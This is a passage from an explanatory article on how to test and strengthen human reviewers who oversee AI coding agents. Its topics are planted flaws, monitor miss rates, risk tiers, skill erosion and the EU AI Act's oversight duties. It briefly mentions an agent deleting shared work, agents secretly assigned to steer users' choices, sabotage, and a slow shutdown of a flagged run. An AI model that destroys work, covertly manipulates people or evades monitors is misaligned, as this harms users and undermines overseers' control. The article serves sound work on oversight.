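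Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind these monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Anthropic's 1,053 testers were approving requests in a coding study rather than investigating flagged records for an AI company, so their results do not fill this gap. Apollo did test one of the monitors, Anthropic's classifier, by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo runs such tests with AI companies, so it may gain if governments require them.

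Testing how often reviewers catch planted flaws would take time. To estimate a detection rate of about 80 per cent to within ten percentage points, a company must show them roughly 60 planted flaws. If reviewers see 50 records a week and one contains a planted flaw (2 per cent, similar to the rate at airports), that takes more than a year. Planting five a week would shorten the test to about three months, but a tenth of the records would then contain a planted flaw, and reviewers would probably become more watchful than usual.

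Planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' past misbehaviour, which includes deleting shared work after misreading an instruction. Flaws based on such a log would look more natural than invented sabotage. Reviewers might still overlook kinds of flaw that are not in the log, just as airport screeners might overlook weapons that are not in their picture library. Each flaw should also fit the surrounding code and the agent's usual style, so that reviewers cannot learn to tell planted flaws from real ones.

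A planted flaw is harder to remove safely than a picture of a gun, because code that a reviewer wrongly approves could end up in a working product, and other agents might build on it. The simplest protection is to change only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did with its testers. For longer work, a company could put the flaw in a separate copy that nobody can release, and have someone outside the review team keep a list of every planted flaw. The reviewer would then have to check the original version as well, just as a screener inspects the bag again after the fictitious weapon disappears. The company should also keep approvals of planted flaws out of its training data, or it would create the loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

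Reviewers should know that the company plants flaws, but not when. Telling them soon after each decision whether a flaw was planted gives them feedback and prevents them from blaming the agent for an error it did not make. Reviewers may dismiss a real attack as another test. The company can reduce this risk by requiring the same response to every suspected flaw until the person who keeps the list of planted flaws confirms that it is on the list.

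Even a well-run test would probably make reviewers look better than they are, because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, people behave differently when they suspect a test. Companies could therefore also check past decisions for errors that reviewers missed, another measure of oversight that Chan and colleagues propose. This finds real errors, but only those that somebody eventually discovers, and Chan and colleagues rate it among their most laborious measures.

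Detection is also only the first step in a response. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until two and a half hours later. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report these delays too.

### Fewer and better decisions

A company can plant flaws to check whether reviewers are missing errors, but it can also give reviewers decisions that are easier to take seriously. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for the whole task before it begins. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with a plan, when the direction is still easy to change and their preferences matter. But many of those rejections may have been about taste,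 so the figures do not show that people find more dangers in a plan.

Researchers could test that directly by placing the same dangerous step either in a plan or in a single permission request. If people caught it 30 per cent of the time in plans and, like Anthropic's testers, 13.6 per cent of the time in requests, about 100 people in each group would usually be enough to show the difference. Planning together does not replace later checks, because an agent can depart from the approved plan.

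*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends sorting an agent's actions by risk, but does not test the scheme. Low-risk actions go ahead automatically, medium-risk actions need confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk actions need independent verification. The scheme depends on accurate sorting, because nobody reviews a dangerous action that has been labeled low-risk. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar practice. He uses the classifier for all his own coding but reviews the agent's work himself when it affects other teams.

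Making people judge for themselves has better experimental support. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think independently, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason not to use them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

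A programmer could make an independent judgement by writing a test from the requirements before the agent starts. A test that a charge and an equal refund leave a balance of zero would have caught the billing defect the first time it ran. One participant in the coding study did something similar after noticing that the supplied example did not cover one of the requirements. The participant wrote a test for that requirement, and it failed. Writing such a test is meaningful work because the test stays in the project and catches the same error if it returns.

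The same problem arises when senior staff approve an agent's proposal to begin an expensive training run or release a new model. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in these proposals too and counting how many proposals the staff override. Such decisions are rare, so a company would need years to collect a useful number, or would have to rely on exercises. The company could also ask each person to write down a decision and the reasons for it before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would work from the first day.

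### Keeping the skill to review

A reviewer needs enough skill to form an independent judgement, and regular use of AI may erode that skill. The most direct evidence comes from a study, described by Gan and Gan, of colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before clinics introduced AI that helps to find adenomas, doctors found at least one in 28.4 per cent of examinations done without AI. Afterwards, that figure fell to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so differences between patients or in doctors' effort may explain some of the fall.

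The evidence on programmers is more about learning new skills than losing old ones. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI help affected how well people learned to use a new set of programming tools, and the effect depended on how they used the help. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty", but no one had measured those skills.

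Employers can keep reviewers in practice by having them regularly write or check code without AI, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand. To find out how much practice is enough, employers could test reviewers every few months on work with planted defects and no AI checker. If reviewers' skill has already fallen when the checker breaks down, the quickest remedy is for them to reject work on weaker evidence of a defect. In Gan and Gan's model, doing this could raise the detection rate of the organisation that had stopped practising from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent, but its reviewers would wrongly reject 20 per cent of good work instead of 5.

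### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require some overseers to have these abilities. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its output, intervene, and override or reverse what it does. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

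These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Programming is not on the list, so most coding agents fall outside Article 14 unless someone uses them as part of a high-risk system.

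Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they would be competent when the automatic checks are unavailable. An organisation could therefore appoint a trained person with full authority to stop the system without knowing whether that person would notice a reason to stop it. A record of how many planted errors its overseers caught, with and without automatic help, would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate or a log of approvals.
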